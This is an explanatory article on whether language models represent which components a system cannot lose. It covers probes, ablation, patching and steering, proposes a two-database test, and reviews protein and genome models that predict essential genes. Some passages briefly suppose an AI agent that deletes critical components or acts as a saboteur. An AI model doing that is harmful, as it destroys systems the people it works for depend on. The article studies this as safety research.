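# Do language models represent which components a system cannot lose?

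## What it means for a model to represent that a component is critical

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which type commands, edit files and change records, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. These agents keep running into an old engineering problem, which is that a system can lose some parts without anyone noticing but stops working if it loses others. Deleting last year's log files usually does no harm, for example, but deleting the only copy of a customer database can put a company out of business.

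Interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks, has tools for checking whether a model represents certain information internally and whether that information affects what the model does. Researchers have mostly used these tools to study things like grammar, facts and board positions. Few studies have directly tested whether a model distinguishes the parts a system can lose from the parts it can't. The question matters for safety because a model that tracked the difference might pause before a destructive step even without an outside rule or filter to stop it. However, a model could also track the difference and still take the step.

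### Criticality as a difference

Let F be a number that measures how well a system does its job. For any set S of components, the criticality of S is

C(S) = F(whole system) − F(system without S)

while everything outside S stays as it is. Nobody repairs anything and nobody brings in a replacement. Biologists measure something close to this when they knock out genes one at a time to find the essential ones, those a cell can't live without. If S contains several components, C(S) is their joint criticality, and it can be total even when each component alone is dispensable.

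Suppose a small web shop has seven components. Customers reach it through a gateway G, which gets its signing keys from a key store K and passes requests to two identical web servers, W1 and W2. Both web servers connect to a database D, a cache C (which stores popular pages so they load faster) and a logger L. An order goes through if G, K, D and at least one web server are working. F is 1 when orders go through and 0 when they don't.

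| Component | Links | Loss if it alone goes |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | 3 | 1 |
| Key store K | 1 | 1 |
| Web server W1 | 4 | 0 |
| Web server W2 | 4 | 0 |
| Database D | 2 | 1 |
| Cache C | 2 | 0 |
| Logger L | 2 | 0 |

Counting links is a poor way to find the critical components. The web servers have the most links, but the shop can lose either one. The key store has only one link, yet no order goes through without it. A more sophisticated measure of the network wouldn't help much either. The database, the cache and the logger have exactly the same links, one to each web server, so swapping their names leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged. No quantity that depends on the shape alone can therefore distinguish the database from the cache. To tell them apart, one has to know that an order needs the database but can do without the cache.

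The web servers are an example of the joint case, since C({W1}) and C({W2}) are both 0 but C({W1, W2}) is 1. Testing the shop one component at a time would show that four can be removed (both web servers, the cache and the logger), but removing all four would stop the shop. This is the dangerous pattern for an agent that cleans up step by step, because the first deletion changes the criticality of what remains. After W1 is removed, W2 is as critical as the database. Only 11 of the 127 ways to remove one or more of the seven components leave orders running.

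Whether a component is critical depends on the choice of F, so a claim that a model represents criticality is incomplete unless it specifies what the component is critical for. The cache would matter if F measured page speed, and the logger might be the most important component to an auditor who needs a record of every payment. F can also take intermediate values. If one web server could carry only 70% of peak traffic, losing the other at peak would lower F by 0.3.

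### Four things a model may hold

After reading a description of the shop, a model might hold any of these:

- A stock association: databases matter, logs and caches mostly don't. The model has this from training and needs nothing from the description.
- The list of links: W1 talks to D, G talks to K, and so on.
- The consequence of removal in this particular system: if K goes, orders stop; if W1 goes, W2 carries on.
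- A reason to hold back: something that makes the model less likely to delete K, or more likely to check first.

The stock association between a component's type and its importance is right about the database, the cache and the logger, and probably the gateway, even without the system's description. It fails only when a system is unusual, for example when nobody has used the database for years or a log file holds the only record of payments. Those are the cases where an agent can do real damage or waste everyone's time. An experiment without them can't distinguish the association from anything deeper.

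The model also needs little computation to get a list of links, because the text states them. To work out what happens when a component is removed, the model has to combine those links with what an order needs and whether another component can do the removed one's job.

A model may also correctly represent what would happen if a component were removed without being restrained from removing it, since a saboteur would want the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) make a related point about recall in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They measured how many name-and-value pairs a model can keep apart within one text, but they do not treat the result as a measure of alignment, because recovering a relation is a separate step from using it in an action.

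### Reading a hidden state

The search for any of these things starts from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token at each layer. Each list has 768 numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer's new state is the old state, plus what attention fetches from earlier tokens, plus what a feed-forward block computes from the result. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes this running sum as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A token's state depends only on the text up to and including that token, which matters a lot later on.

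A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden state. In the simplest form, it multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, called the probe's direction. If a probe predicts criticality well on texts it hasn't seen, the hidden states contain that information in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that the model worked it out, since the probe may have learned the task from cruder information in those states.

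That last worry is why probes need control baselines. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a linear probe to read parts of speech from GPT-2, an early language model, and it scored 89.56%. The same probe scored 38.84% on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58%. When they instead gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag, so that there was no grammar to find, the probe on the trained model still reached 48.75%. A score in the forties would therefore have been very little evidence that GPT-2 represents parts of speech. Accuracy on the arbitrary tags fell to 35.76% on the random-weight copy, so this control reflects the hidden states as well as the probe's own capacity to learn.

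The most important baseline for criticality is a classifier given only the words. It would score very well on a dataset full of critical databases and disposable logs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier findings in which probes scored highly by exploiting superficial context, or picked up features that the model did not use for its task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) has a neat way to handle this problem. It studies texts in which objects sit in and move between boxes, and uses separate sets of probes for where every object ends up, what the queried box contains, and which objects the text has mentioned. The mention probes separate whether the model represents an object's location from whether the text mentioned the object.

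Probing requires someone to pick the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features first and people name them afterwards. This second network learns to rebuild a hidden state from a much longer list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Each entry in the longer list corresponds to a direction, or feature, which people name by looking at the texts that activate it. This method can find features that nobody thought to look for, but the names are interpretations. A feature labelled "dangerous deletion" might respond to criticality, to the word "delete" or to an anxious tone. Zhang and colleagues list further problems: some features never activate, broad features can absorb specific ones, and a reconstruction with small errors may still behave differently from the original model. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026)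 notes that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently beat simple linear probes on probing tasks.

### Changing a hidden state

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by interfering with it. Ablation removes a part of the model or of its hidden state and measures the change in output. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as the output with the part altered minus the output in the normal run. Apart from the sign, this is the criticality formula, with the model as the system and one of its internal parts as the component. As with the two web servers, a part can look useless because another part does the same job.

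Unlike ablation, which deletes part of the model's computation, activation patching replaces it. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The classic form is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Given a sentence about the Space Needle, the model predicts "Seattle". They add noise to the tokens that name the tower until the model no longer makes that prediction, then put back the original hidden states one at a time and measure how far each one restores it. They found that feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact at the tokens naming the subject, and that attention carries it to the end of the sentence in later layers.

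More recent patching work concerns information that exists only in the text at hand, which is closer to what representing criticality requires. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and swapped hidden states between paired texts. The swaps changed which name or food the model retrieved, and the pattern of changes distinguished three routes to the answer: its position in the list, the word paired with it, and a direct pointer to it. With 20 groups in the list, the positional route worked well at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of behavior in the middle. In *Context Is King* (2026), the prompt imposes an order on familiar items that conflicts with the order the model learned in training. When the model reasoned step by step, patching the state of an item made the final answer follow the imposed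 order every time, and the trained order at most 14% of the time. This is good evidence that a state can carry what the text says rather than what is usually true. However, both studies are about connection and order, and neither tested what happens when something is removed.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. The direction may come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a difference of averages. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a difference of averages, again with texts that contain two pairs and a question about one of them. It averages the state at the question over many texts that ask about the first pair, and does the same for the second pair. It then subtracts one average and adds the other to test whether the model now gives the other pair's answer. The averages are computed on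 half of the names and tested on the other half, so the direction can't simply encode particular names. A successful steer shows that a direction *can* change behavior. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without intervention, and a push towards "critical" might make a model cautious merely by inducing alarm.

### Why one deleted direction proves little

One way to combine probing and ablation is to find a direction with a probe, delete it, and measure how the model's performance changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential example, deleted grammatical properties from the hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words from the words around them. Because one deletion leaves traces, it used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes its directions, and repeats on what remains until no probe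 beats guessing the most common label. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while deleting an equal number of random directions cut it to 56.47%. A probe could also identify where phrases begin with 85.12% accuracy, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much deleting the property harmed word prediction.

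The random control later cast doubt on the method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. In those two, INLP had applied more than 760 projections to states of only 768 numbers, and deletion on that scale wrecks a state whichever directions it targets. Two less destructive methods did better on this control. Mean projection, which takes its directions from the average state of each class, needed 45 deletions for fine-grained parts of speech. These lowered accuracy to 65.39%, while 45 random deletions left it at 93.85%.

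Many studies still delete only a single direction, then treat a large drop in performance as proof that the model needs the information and no drop as proof that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) tested whether the deletion removes the information by training a fresh probe on the altered states. Jiang used small networks of five designs (a transformer and four alternatives) on three tasks that require keeping a running tally. The networks had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity), compose shuffles of three objects, or count how deeply brackets were nested. Four training runs for each combination of design and task gave 60 cases.

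In 58 of the 60 cases, the fresh probe's accuracy came within 0.02 of its value before the deletion. In a transformer on the bracket task, for example, it was 1.000 both before and after.

A two-number example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, so that its hidden state is (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second number and score just as well. If the rest of the network relied on the first number, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it relied on the second, performance doesn't change even though the network needs y. Neither result therefore shows whether the network needs y. Similarly, taking out W1, one of the shop's web servers, doesn't show whether the shop can manage without web servers.

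To test necessity, Jiang used INLP to keep deleting directions until newly trained probes failed or 100 directions were gone, then compared the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same size. On parity and shuffles, deleting one direction had removed between 0 and 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while the matched random deletions removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore did depend on the information, even though deleting one direction had done little damage. On brackets, the erasure deleted all 100 directions from a layer only 128 numbers wide, so the fair comparison is at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83%, against 4% for random deletions.

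One exception was a network trained on parity that lost nothing after a complete erasure, so whatever it used was not linearly readable at that layer. The results for two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, are also less clear. On parity they lost 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% after random deletions, but the erasures were mostly partial because only 4 of 16 pretrained runs reached the point where probes failed. The best layer for reading a property was also not the layer where deleting it did the most damage. On brackets, Pythia's probe did best at layer 11, while deleting its direction hurt most at layer 7.

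These networks are tiny compared with any model that could run a company's servers, and the erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, but the lesson still applies to larger models. If someone erases a "criticality direction" from a large model and it refuses dangerous deletions exactly as before, they can't conclude that the refusals come from somewhere else without refitting the probe after the erasure.

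### A test that surface words cannot pass

A test for criticality has to block the stock association and the word counts from the start. Here is a design that does, offered as a proposal with no results behind it yet. A short text introduces an orders database and a billing database, both of which the business needs. It says that a standby server, which takes over if something fails, copies one of them and leaves out the other. It ends by listing both. The database without a copy is the critical one: if it goes, its function goes too, whereas the standby can stand in for the other. Half of the texts give the copy to billing and half to orders, and the order of the closing list varies independently. (A study of physical danger in a planner's hidden states balances its examples in a similar spirit.)

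A classifier that adds up word cues might give *a* points if the closing mention it is judging says "orders", and *b* points if the text says that the standby copies orders.

| Standby copies | Closing mention | Critical? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | orders | yes | a |
| billing | billing | no | 0 |
| orders | orders | no | a + b |
| orders | billing | yes | b |

The scores for the two critical cases sum to a + b, and so do the scores for the two safe ones. Within any one text, b adds the same amount to both mentions, so only a affects which mention ranks higher. The classifier therefore picks the same database in every text and is right in half of them. The AUC, which is the chance that a random critical mention outranks a random safe one, is exactly 0.5 for every choice of a and b. Raw accuracy is a worse measure because a lucky threshold can get three of the four rows right,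 and the resulting 75% would look like success.

The probe reads the hidden state at each *closing* mention because, at the first mention of "orders database", the text hasn't yet said which database has a copy, and a state can't contain what comes later. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that the early state may still serve as an address to which the model attaches the fact afterwards, so we can't conclude anything about the model from a failed probe at the first mention. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed mentions of entities for their condition in stories where things change, and compared its probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common final state and another that assumes nothing changed. It found only slightly more of the information at mentions of the right entity than at mentions of others. In the two-database test, the state at "billing"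 may therefore also contain a good deal of information about orders.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests whether models encode which of two events causes the other. Two of its methods are worth copying. It keeps both members of a matched pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, and it reruns the probe with shuffled labels. Its main finding is that models can encode the direction of cause while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it, so wrong answers alone don't show that a model lacks the representation.

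Even a clear success would not be conclusive. The text should name each database equally often ("copies billing and leaves out orders"), or the model could pass by tracking which name appears more. Probes can also sometimes read either/or combinations from trained networks that have no apparent use for them. A second probe, for something equally arbitrary such as which database the staff newsletter praised, would show whether the model represents copying any differently.

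The larger doubt is that a probe trained only on these texts may have learned "has no copy" and nothing about the consequences of loss. To test this, the texts need to vary the reason a database can be safely lost. In some, a standby holds a copy; in others, a second region serves the same data, or the business has stopped using the database. If a probe trained on one kind of text also works on the others, it is much more likely to be reading criticality. It is also easy to add texts about joint deletions, since deleting a standby together with the database it copies is as bad as deleting a database that has no copy.

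Patching then tests whether the model uses this representation. In a text where the orders database has no copy, we replace the hidden state at its last mention with the state from the twin text, where it does have one. The word is the same in both texts and only its circumstances differ. When asked "can the orders database be deleted?", the model should shift from no towards yes, and its answer about billing should not change. Ravulapalli and Chadha ask for the same selectivity in any intervention on a model's bindings. Because of the gap that *Causal Tongue-Tie* describes, it is better to measure how far the probabilities of "yes" and "no" move than to check only whether the answer flips. Jiang's patching measure does this by reporting the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch removes.

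A patch with no effect would be hard to interpret, because the sentence about the standby is still in the text and the model can go back to it when the question arrives. The two sources of information are redundant, like the two web servers, so patching both places would help. A failure on a long inventory would also be ambiguous, because the model may have lost track of which fact belongs to which name. Across 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell more than halfway to chance ranged from 3 to 24. If the patch does flip the answer, that only shows an effect on how the model answers a question. To test whether the same state would make an agent less likely to delete a component, the experimenter has to give the model a delete command and a reason to use it, apply the same patch, and count how often the model runs the command.

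## Essential genes in a language model of whole proteomes

Biologists have removed genes one at a time in dozens of species to see what breaks. Companies rarely do this with the parts of a live system, so most claims about which parts of a software system are critical rest on judgment. If F is 1 when a cell grows and 0 when it doesn't, then gene g is essential when C({g}) = 1. The gene experiments provide a ground truth for checking whether a language model learns which components are critical without being taught.

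### How biologists find essential genes

The most direct way to test whether a gene is essential is to delete it and see whether the cells still grow. If the gene is essential, no living cells remain to study, so biologists also build conditional knockouts, in which the gene works until they switch it off. Transposon mutagenesis tests the genes of a whole genome at once. A transposon is a piece of DNA that inserts itself roughly at random and breaks whatever gene it lands in. Biologists introduce transposons into a large population of cells, let the survivors multiply, and then sequence their DNA. If no survivor has an insertion in a particular gene, that gene is probably essential. RNA interference destroys a gene's messenger RNA, which lowers the gene's activity without removing the gene. *A Computational Framework Based on Ensemble Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on predicting essential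 genes, describes such experiments as relatively reliable but expensive and slow.

Results from gene-removal experiments hold only for the conditions tested. For example, a bacterium can survive without a gene for making an amino acid only if its food contains that amino acid. Whether a gene is essential also depends on the cell's other genes, because a gene with a backup becomes essential once the backup is gone. Most of the data, however, come from removing one gene at a time. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, has about 4,000 proteins and therefore about 8 million pairs of them. Yeast geneticists have tested a large share of the pairs in their organism, but for most species there is little data on which genes a cell cannot lose together.

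### Proteins as tokens

A proteome is the set of all proteins a genome encodes. Ordinary protein language models read one protein at a time, as a string of amino acids, so they have no information about what else the cell contains. In *ProteomeLM*, Malbranke, Zalaffi and Bitbol (2026) trained a transformer on whole proteomes, with each protein as a single token.

Each protein enters the model as two lists of numbers. The first comes from ESM-Cambrian (ESM-C), a protein language model that turns the amino acid sequence into 1,152 numbers. The second, the functional encoding, identifies the protein's family. It is the average of the ESM-C lists for the protein's relatives in other species, which descend from the same ancestral gene and have usually kept the same function. This encoding replaces the information about word order that a text model would get, because gene order carries little meaning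 across distant species.

During training, the model loses the ESM-C list for a random half of the proteins but keeps their functional encodings. It has to reconstruct the missing lists from the rest of the proteome. Let x be the true list, x̄ the functional encoding and x̂ the model's prediction. The training loss compares the true deviation from the family, r = x − x̄, with the predicted one, r̂ = x̂ − x̄:

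Loss = (1 − cos θ) + (‖r̂‖ − ‖r‖)²

where θ is the angle between r and r̂. Malbranke and colleagues chose this loss because a model trained on plain squared error drifted towards copying the family average. Their loss rewards the model for predicting how this organism's version of a protein differs from its relatives, given the other proteins around it.

The training data were 31,947 proteomes with about 160 million proteins, from bacteria and viruses to humans. The data contain no essentiality labels, and the model never has to predict what happens to a cell that loses a protein. It learns which proteins occur together and vary together, so any information about essentiality in its hidden states would be a by-product of learning those patterns.

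The model's attention assigns a weight to every pair of proteins, and Malbranke and colleagues checked whether those weights were higher for pairs known to interact physically. One attention head in the third layer of a 36-million-parameter version reached an AUC of 0.92 in *E. coli*, without any training on interactions. Attention heads also identified pairs of genes that are active together, with an AUC of at least 0.92 in *E. coli*, yeast and humans. For proteins that bind each other or belong to the same complex, AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. This is good evidence that the model represents connections between proteins, but a protein can have many partners and still be dispensable.

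### Predicting which genes are essential

Malbranke and colleagues tested for essentiality by freezing ProteomeLM and training a classifier, ProteomeLM-Ess, on its hidden states. The labels came from OGEE, a database of 127 experimental studies with 213,608 labeled genes from 91 species. They matched 87 genomes to protein sequences, trained on 83 of these, and held out yeast and four strains of *E. coli* entirely. Within the 83, they grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 40% similar and put each group entirely in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognizing near copies.

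Classifiers that used ProteomeLM's hidden states clearly beat a similar classifier that used only the ESM-C lists. Middle layers worked best, and larger models did better. The best classifier used layer 8 of the largest model, which has 328 million parameters, and reached an AUC of 0.93. The effect of size is a little surprising, because the largest model had overfitted its training data. It was no better than the 112-million-parameter version at reconstructing hidden proteins, and worse at finding interactions without supervision. Better prediction of essentiality therefore doesn't come only from a better fit to the pretraining task.

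The harder tests used genomes the classifier had never seen, including those of two synthetic cells, which are bacteria whose genomes people designed and built.

| Organism | AUC |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.95 |
| Yeast | 0.81 |
| JCVI-Syn1.0, a synthetic bacterium | 0.88 |
| JCVI-Syn3A, a synthetic bacterium with a nearly minimal genome | 0.83 |

An AUC can look better than the list of genes a biologist would get. For each organism, Malbranke and colleagues also labeled the N highest-scoring genes as essential, where N is the number of essential genes that experiments had found. In *E. coli*, this list included 71% of the essential genes and 2% of the nonessential ones. Because the list is as long as the true one, its precision is also 71%, so about three in ten of its genes are nonessential. The list would probably be worse in practice, since nobody knows N without doing the experiments.

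Still, this tests criticality in the strict sense, because the labels record what happened when people removed components. The classifier predicts these labels well in organisms it hasn't seen, but it remains unclear which information it uses.

### Conservation as a shortcut

Essential genes tend to be conserved, meaning that nearly every species has them and they change slowly. A lineage that loses one dies out. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing old, universal protein families, such as those in the ribosome (the machine that builds proteins), without any information about what would happen to this particular cell if it lost the gene.

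Cruder features can also help predict which genes are essential. *Bacterial genome reductions*, a review of work on stripping down bacterial genomes, lists the features that earlier classifiers used, including a gene's chemical composition, protein length, DNA strand, interaction partners and activity. Comparing ProteomeLM with ESM-C is a useful control here, since a protein's own sequence already reveals its length and much about its family. But ESM-C lacks both the rest of the proteome and the functional encoding, so ProteomeLM's gain could come from either one.

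Splitting the data by sequence similarity doesn't settle this. Two distant relatives can be less than 40% similar and end up on opposite sides of the split, while their functional encodings still mark them as the same family. The paper also describes the 40% rule only for the 83 training genomes, so an *E. coli* gene may have a close, labeled relative in another bacterium that the classifier trained on.

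A better baseline would ignore the organism and predict, for each gene, the share of other species in which the gene's relatives are essential. The informative cases are then the families that are essential in some species and dispensable in others. If we compare species within one such family, a classifier that only detects universal families gives every species about the same score and gets an AUC near 0.5, while one that uses the rest of the cell should do better.

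The two synthetic cells allow an even cleaner test. Biologists made Syn3A by removing genes from Syn1.0, so most of its proteins are the same, but some backup genes are gone. A gene that Syn1.0 can lose may therefore be essential in Syn3A. If the classifier scores such a gene higher in Syn3A, the protein's own sequence can't explain the increase, because it is the same in both cells. The classifier rescales its input for each genome, so the change in score should be compared with the change for genes whose status stayed the same. The overall AUCs of 0.88 and 0.83 don't show whether the scores of newly essential genes rise.

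The classifier is another reason for caution. Its hidden layer has 2,048 units, so it can compute combinations of its inputs that ProteomeLM may never have computed. With 1,152 inputs, such a layer would have about 2.4 million weights, roughly eleven per labeled gene in OGEE. A linear probe and a second run with shuffled labels would show how much of the result comes from the hidden states.

Malbranke and colleagues also did not intervene on the model. One could delete each protein from the input, measure how much worse the model reconstructs the others, and check whether removing essential proteins hurts reconstruction most. This would be close to a knockout inside the model, but during training the model received at most 4,096 proteins at a time, randomly sampled from any larger proteome. When a protein was missing from a human or fly input, it was therefore usually because the sampling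 had left it out, not because the organism lacked it. The *E. coli* proteome is small enough to avoid most of this problem.

Malbranke and colleagues name joint essentiality, and essentiality that varies with the environment, as possible extensions. They attribute the model's weaker performance on eukaryotes, the group that includes yeast, plants and animals, to scarcer data and more complex genomes. Yeast's many duplicate genes, left by an ancient doubling of its genome, may be another reason, and they suggest why it matters to study genes in pairs. A duplicate can make even a highly conserved gene dispensable, and a classifier based on conservation would wrongly label that gene essential.

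### Broken genes and unlikely DNA

Evo, a family of genome models from the Arc Institute, offers a test that needs no labels and no classifier. These models learn to predict DNA one letter at a time, so they assign a probability to any stretch of genome. To test a gene, researchers insert premature stop codons, three-letter signals that end a protein too early, near its start. They then compute

score = log p(broken sequence) − log p(original sequence)

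and predict that the genes with the most negative scores are essential. This is a zero-shot test, meaning that the model gets no training on the task.

The first Evo model, from 2024, was tested against essentiality experiments in 56 bacterial genomes and two phages (viruses that infect bacteria). Its scores had a statistically significant association with essentiality in 49 of the 58. Among the best results were AUCs of 0.90 for one phage, lambda, and 0.84 for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When given only the gene, Evo did about as well as conservation alone. It did clearly better than conservation when given about 8,000 letters of DNA that included the gene's surroundings, but extending this to 66,000 letters barely changed the average. The surrounding DNA may simply help the model identify the gene, since bacterial genes with related functions often sit next to each other.

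In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, March 2026), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found that Evo 2 matched the first model on these bacterial and phage genomes. They also tested human genes for long noncoding RNAs, which have functions in the cell but don't encode proteins. They scrambled 100 letters at a time and compared 46 genes that were essential in every cell line tested with 5,417 that were essential in none. Evo 2 was substantially better at telling the two groups apart than Nucleotide Transformer, another genome model, and other sequence-based measures. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* notes that a different model, megaDNA, can also predict essential genes zero-shot.

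It makes sense that a model could learn this from DNA alone. Natural selection removes organisms with a broken essential gene, much as a transposon experiment does, so the genomes of living species used for training almost never contain one. The score therefore measures how unusual a broken gene is in nature, which is an effect of criticality rather than criticality itself. A model could learn that certain genes never appear broken without representing what the cell needs them for.

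Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, tested models on DNA unlike that found in nature. Their benchmark, Nullsettes, starts from artificial expression cassettes, short pieces of DNA with everything a cell needs to make one protein. A cassette has a promoter, where the cell starts copying the DNA into RNA, then a start codon, the protein's coding sequence, a stop codon and a terminator, where copying ends. The cassettes work in real cells, but they combine parts from unrelated species, and many have promoters made of random DNA.

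Jiang and colleagues broke cassettes by moving one part to a position where it can't function, for example by putting the terminator before the coding sequence. A broken cassette still has all its parts, but the cell can't make a working protein from it. They used 19 such rearrangements for bacterial cassettes and 11 for yeast and human cassettes. A model counted as detecting a rearrangement if it gave the broken cassettes significantly lower probability than the working ones.

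Of twelve models, nine detected fewer than half of the rearrangements on at least one of five datasets. Only GENERanno and the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 did well on all five. GENERanno has a fourteenth as many parameters as that version of Evo 2, and its training data concentrated on active parts of genomes. Even Evo 2 detected rearrangements better when it assigned the original cassette a higher probability. On *E. coli* cassettes with random promoters, one version of Nucleotide Transformer failed almost completely when the original's log-probability score was below −27 and succeeded more than 80% of the time when it was above −22. Fewer models detected the rearrangements that broke more steps of protein production, although these should be the easiest to detect if the models worked out the consequences.

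Nullsettes concerns whether a gene works, not whether the organism needs it, so it doesn't contradict Evo's essentiality results. It does limit how widely they apply, because a score based on probability is most reliable in genomes that resemble the training data and would deserve less trust in a heavily engineered organism. The model's hidden states may also contain information that its output probabilities don't. Brixi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Evo 2 that activates right after mutations that ruin a human protein, such as premature stops, and less after milder ones. This feature responds to damage, so connecting it to criticality would require checking whether it responds more strongly when the damaged gene is essential.

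### Models that learned about genes from text

General-purpose language models, by contrast, are trained on text that describes knockout experiments, so they can recall that a gene is essential just as they recall a capital city. A correct answer about a well-known gene is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what removing that gene would do.

Written descriptions of genes can also contain the answers to the test a model is given, and this can be hard to notice, as Wu, Chen and colleagues showed in *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (November 2026). They studied methods such as GenePT, which runs a short description of each gene through a text model and uses the resulting numbers to predict the gene's properties. A common test is to predict the gene's entries in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of gene functions. But for 6,172 of 19,256 human protein-coding genes (32.1%),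 software had written the description from those same entries. The share was 58% among genes with one to ten publications.

Wu and colleagues removed the generated descriptions and retrained the classifiers. For genes with one to ten publications, the AUC fell by 0.078 with a linear probe and by 0.033 with a small neural network. The exact sizes of these drops are provisional, because the scoring program mishandled ties and the team no longer has the original predictions to rescore. They also found that a predictor that ignores the gene and scores every function by its usual frequency reaches an AUC of 0.796 across all genes, compared with 0.883 for a linear probe on the full text.

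These figures concern gene function. The essentiality test used DepMap, a project that measures how much losing each gene harms cancer cells. In that test, the generated descriptions raised the neural network's AUC by only about 0.02. This gain may not be a leak, since knowing what a gene does can legitimately help predict whether a cell needs it.

The new benchmark in the same paper includes a group of tests from outside the Gene Ontology, one of which is DepMap essentiality. For genes with at most ten publications, descriptions that GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote without being given any source text averaged an AUC of 0.643 across these tests. That is only slightly better than the gene's symbol alone (0.623) and worse than ESM2, a model that reads only protein sequences (0.690). The average is only a rough guide to essentiality because it includes other properties, such as where in the body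 a gene is active.

The benchmark also measures whether co-essential genes, meaning genes whose loss hurts the same cell lines, have similar representations. The best sequence model for little-studied genes reached an AUC of 0.627 on this, compared with 0.557 for the symbol alone. Co-essentiality is closer to the opposite of joint criticality. If two genes back each other up, losing either one alone does no harm, so a co-essentiality test gives no reason to pair them.

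A language model might be able to reason its way to the effect of a change it has never read about. Yuan, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (June 2026), using prompts from an earlier system, VCWorld. Given a type of cell, a drug and a gene, the model reasons step by step from biomedical knowledge and predicts whether the drug will change the gene's activity. On melanoma cells, one of the models said "yes" in 92.1% of its answers, although the true rate was 29.0%. The explanations were plausible, but the model could give one whenever any pathway or disease linked the drug to the gene, whether or not the gene responded in the experiment.

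The same confusion between links and consequences appears in models that read English. Yuan and colleagues showed this with a baseline that ignores the drug and predicts only how often each gene changes in general. This baseline often matched or beat the language models on the usual scores. They then held the gene fixed and measured whether a model could rank the drugs that change it above those that don't. The baseline scores 0.5 on this test by design, and the language models also scored close to 0.5.

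Showing the model contrasting evidence helped. For each question, the method finds related drugs and separates those that changed the same gene from those that didn't. A simple weighted vote over this evidence, with no language model, raised the AUC for a fixed gene from 0.500 to 0.627. With the evidence in the prompt, the overall AUC of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 0.365 to 0.862. But the prompt also contained the vote's result, so part of that gain may come from the model repeating it. The highlighted models have 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026, and the measurements cover gene activity, not survival. Holding the gene fixed would work just as well for testing essentiality and larger models.

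### Changing two genes at once

Research on pairs of genes comes closest to joint criticality, although it too measures gene activity. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells. The task was to predict the activity of 1,000 genes after an experiment increased the activity of two others. The models could train on all 100 single-gene experiments and half of the 124 pairs.

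The baseline simply adds up the separate effects. If y(A) is the measured activity with gene A turned up and y(0) is the activity in untouched cells, it predicts

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

For the web shop, this rule would predict that losing both web servers has an effect of 0 + 0 = 0, but losing both stops every order. The rule can't represent a backup, so any model that had learned how genes work together should have an advantage over it. Yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than the rule.

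Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found 5,035 cases where the sum is wrong, among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model was better at finding these cases than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models mostly predicted buffering interactions, where the joint effect is smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted synergistic ones, where it is larger, and were usually wrong when they did. Losing two genes that back each other up is an extreme case of synergy. For changes to single genes that had not been changed in the training data, no model consistently beat a linear model or even the average of that data.

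Miller and colleagues disputed this kind of result in an October 2025 preprint, *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*. Judging by its title, the disagreement is about how to score the predictions, which does matter. But the additive rule is informative, since it uses the measured effect of each gene, and it has held up in later work.

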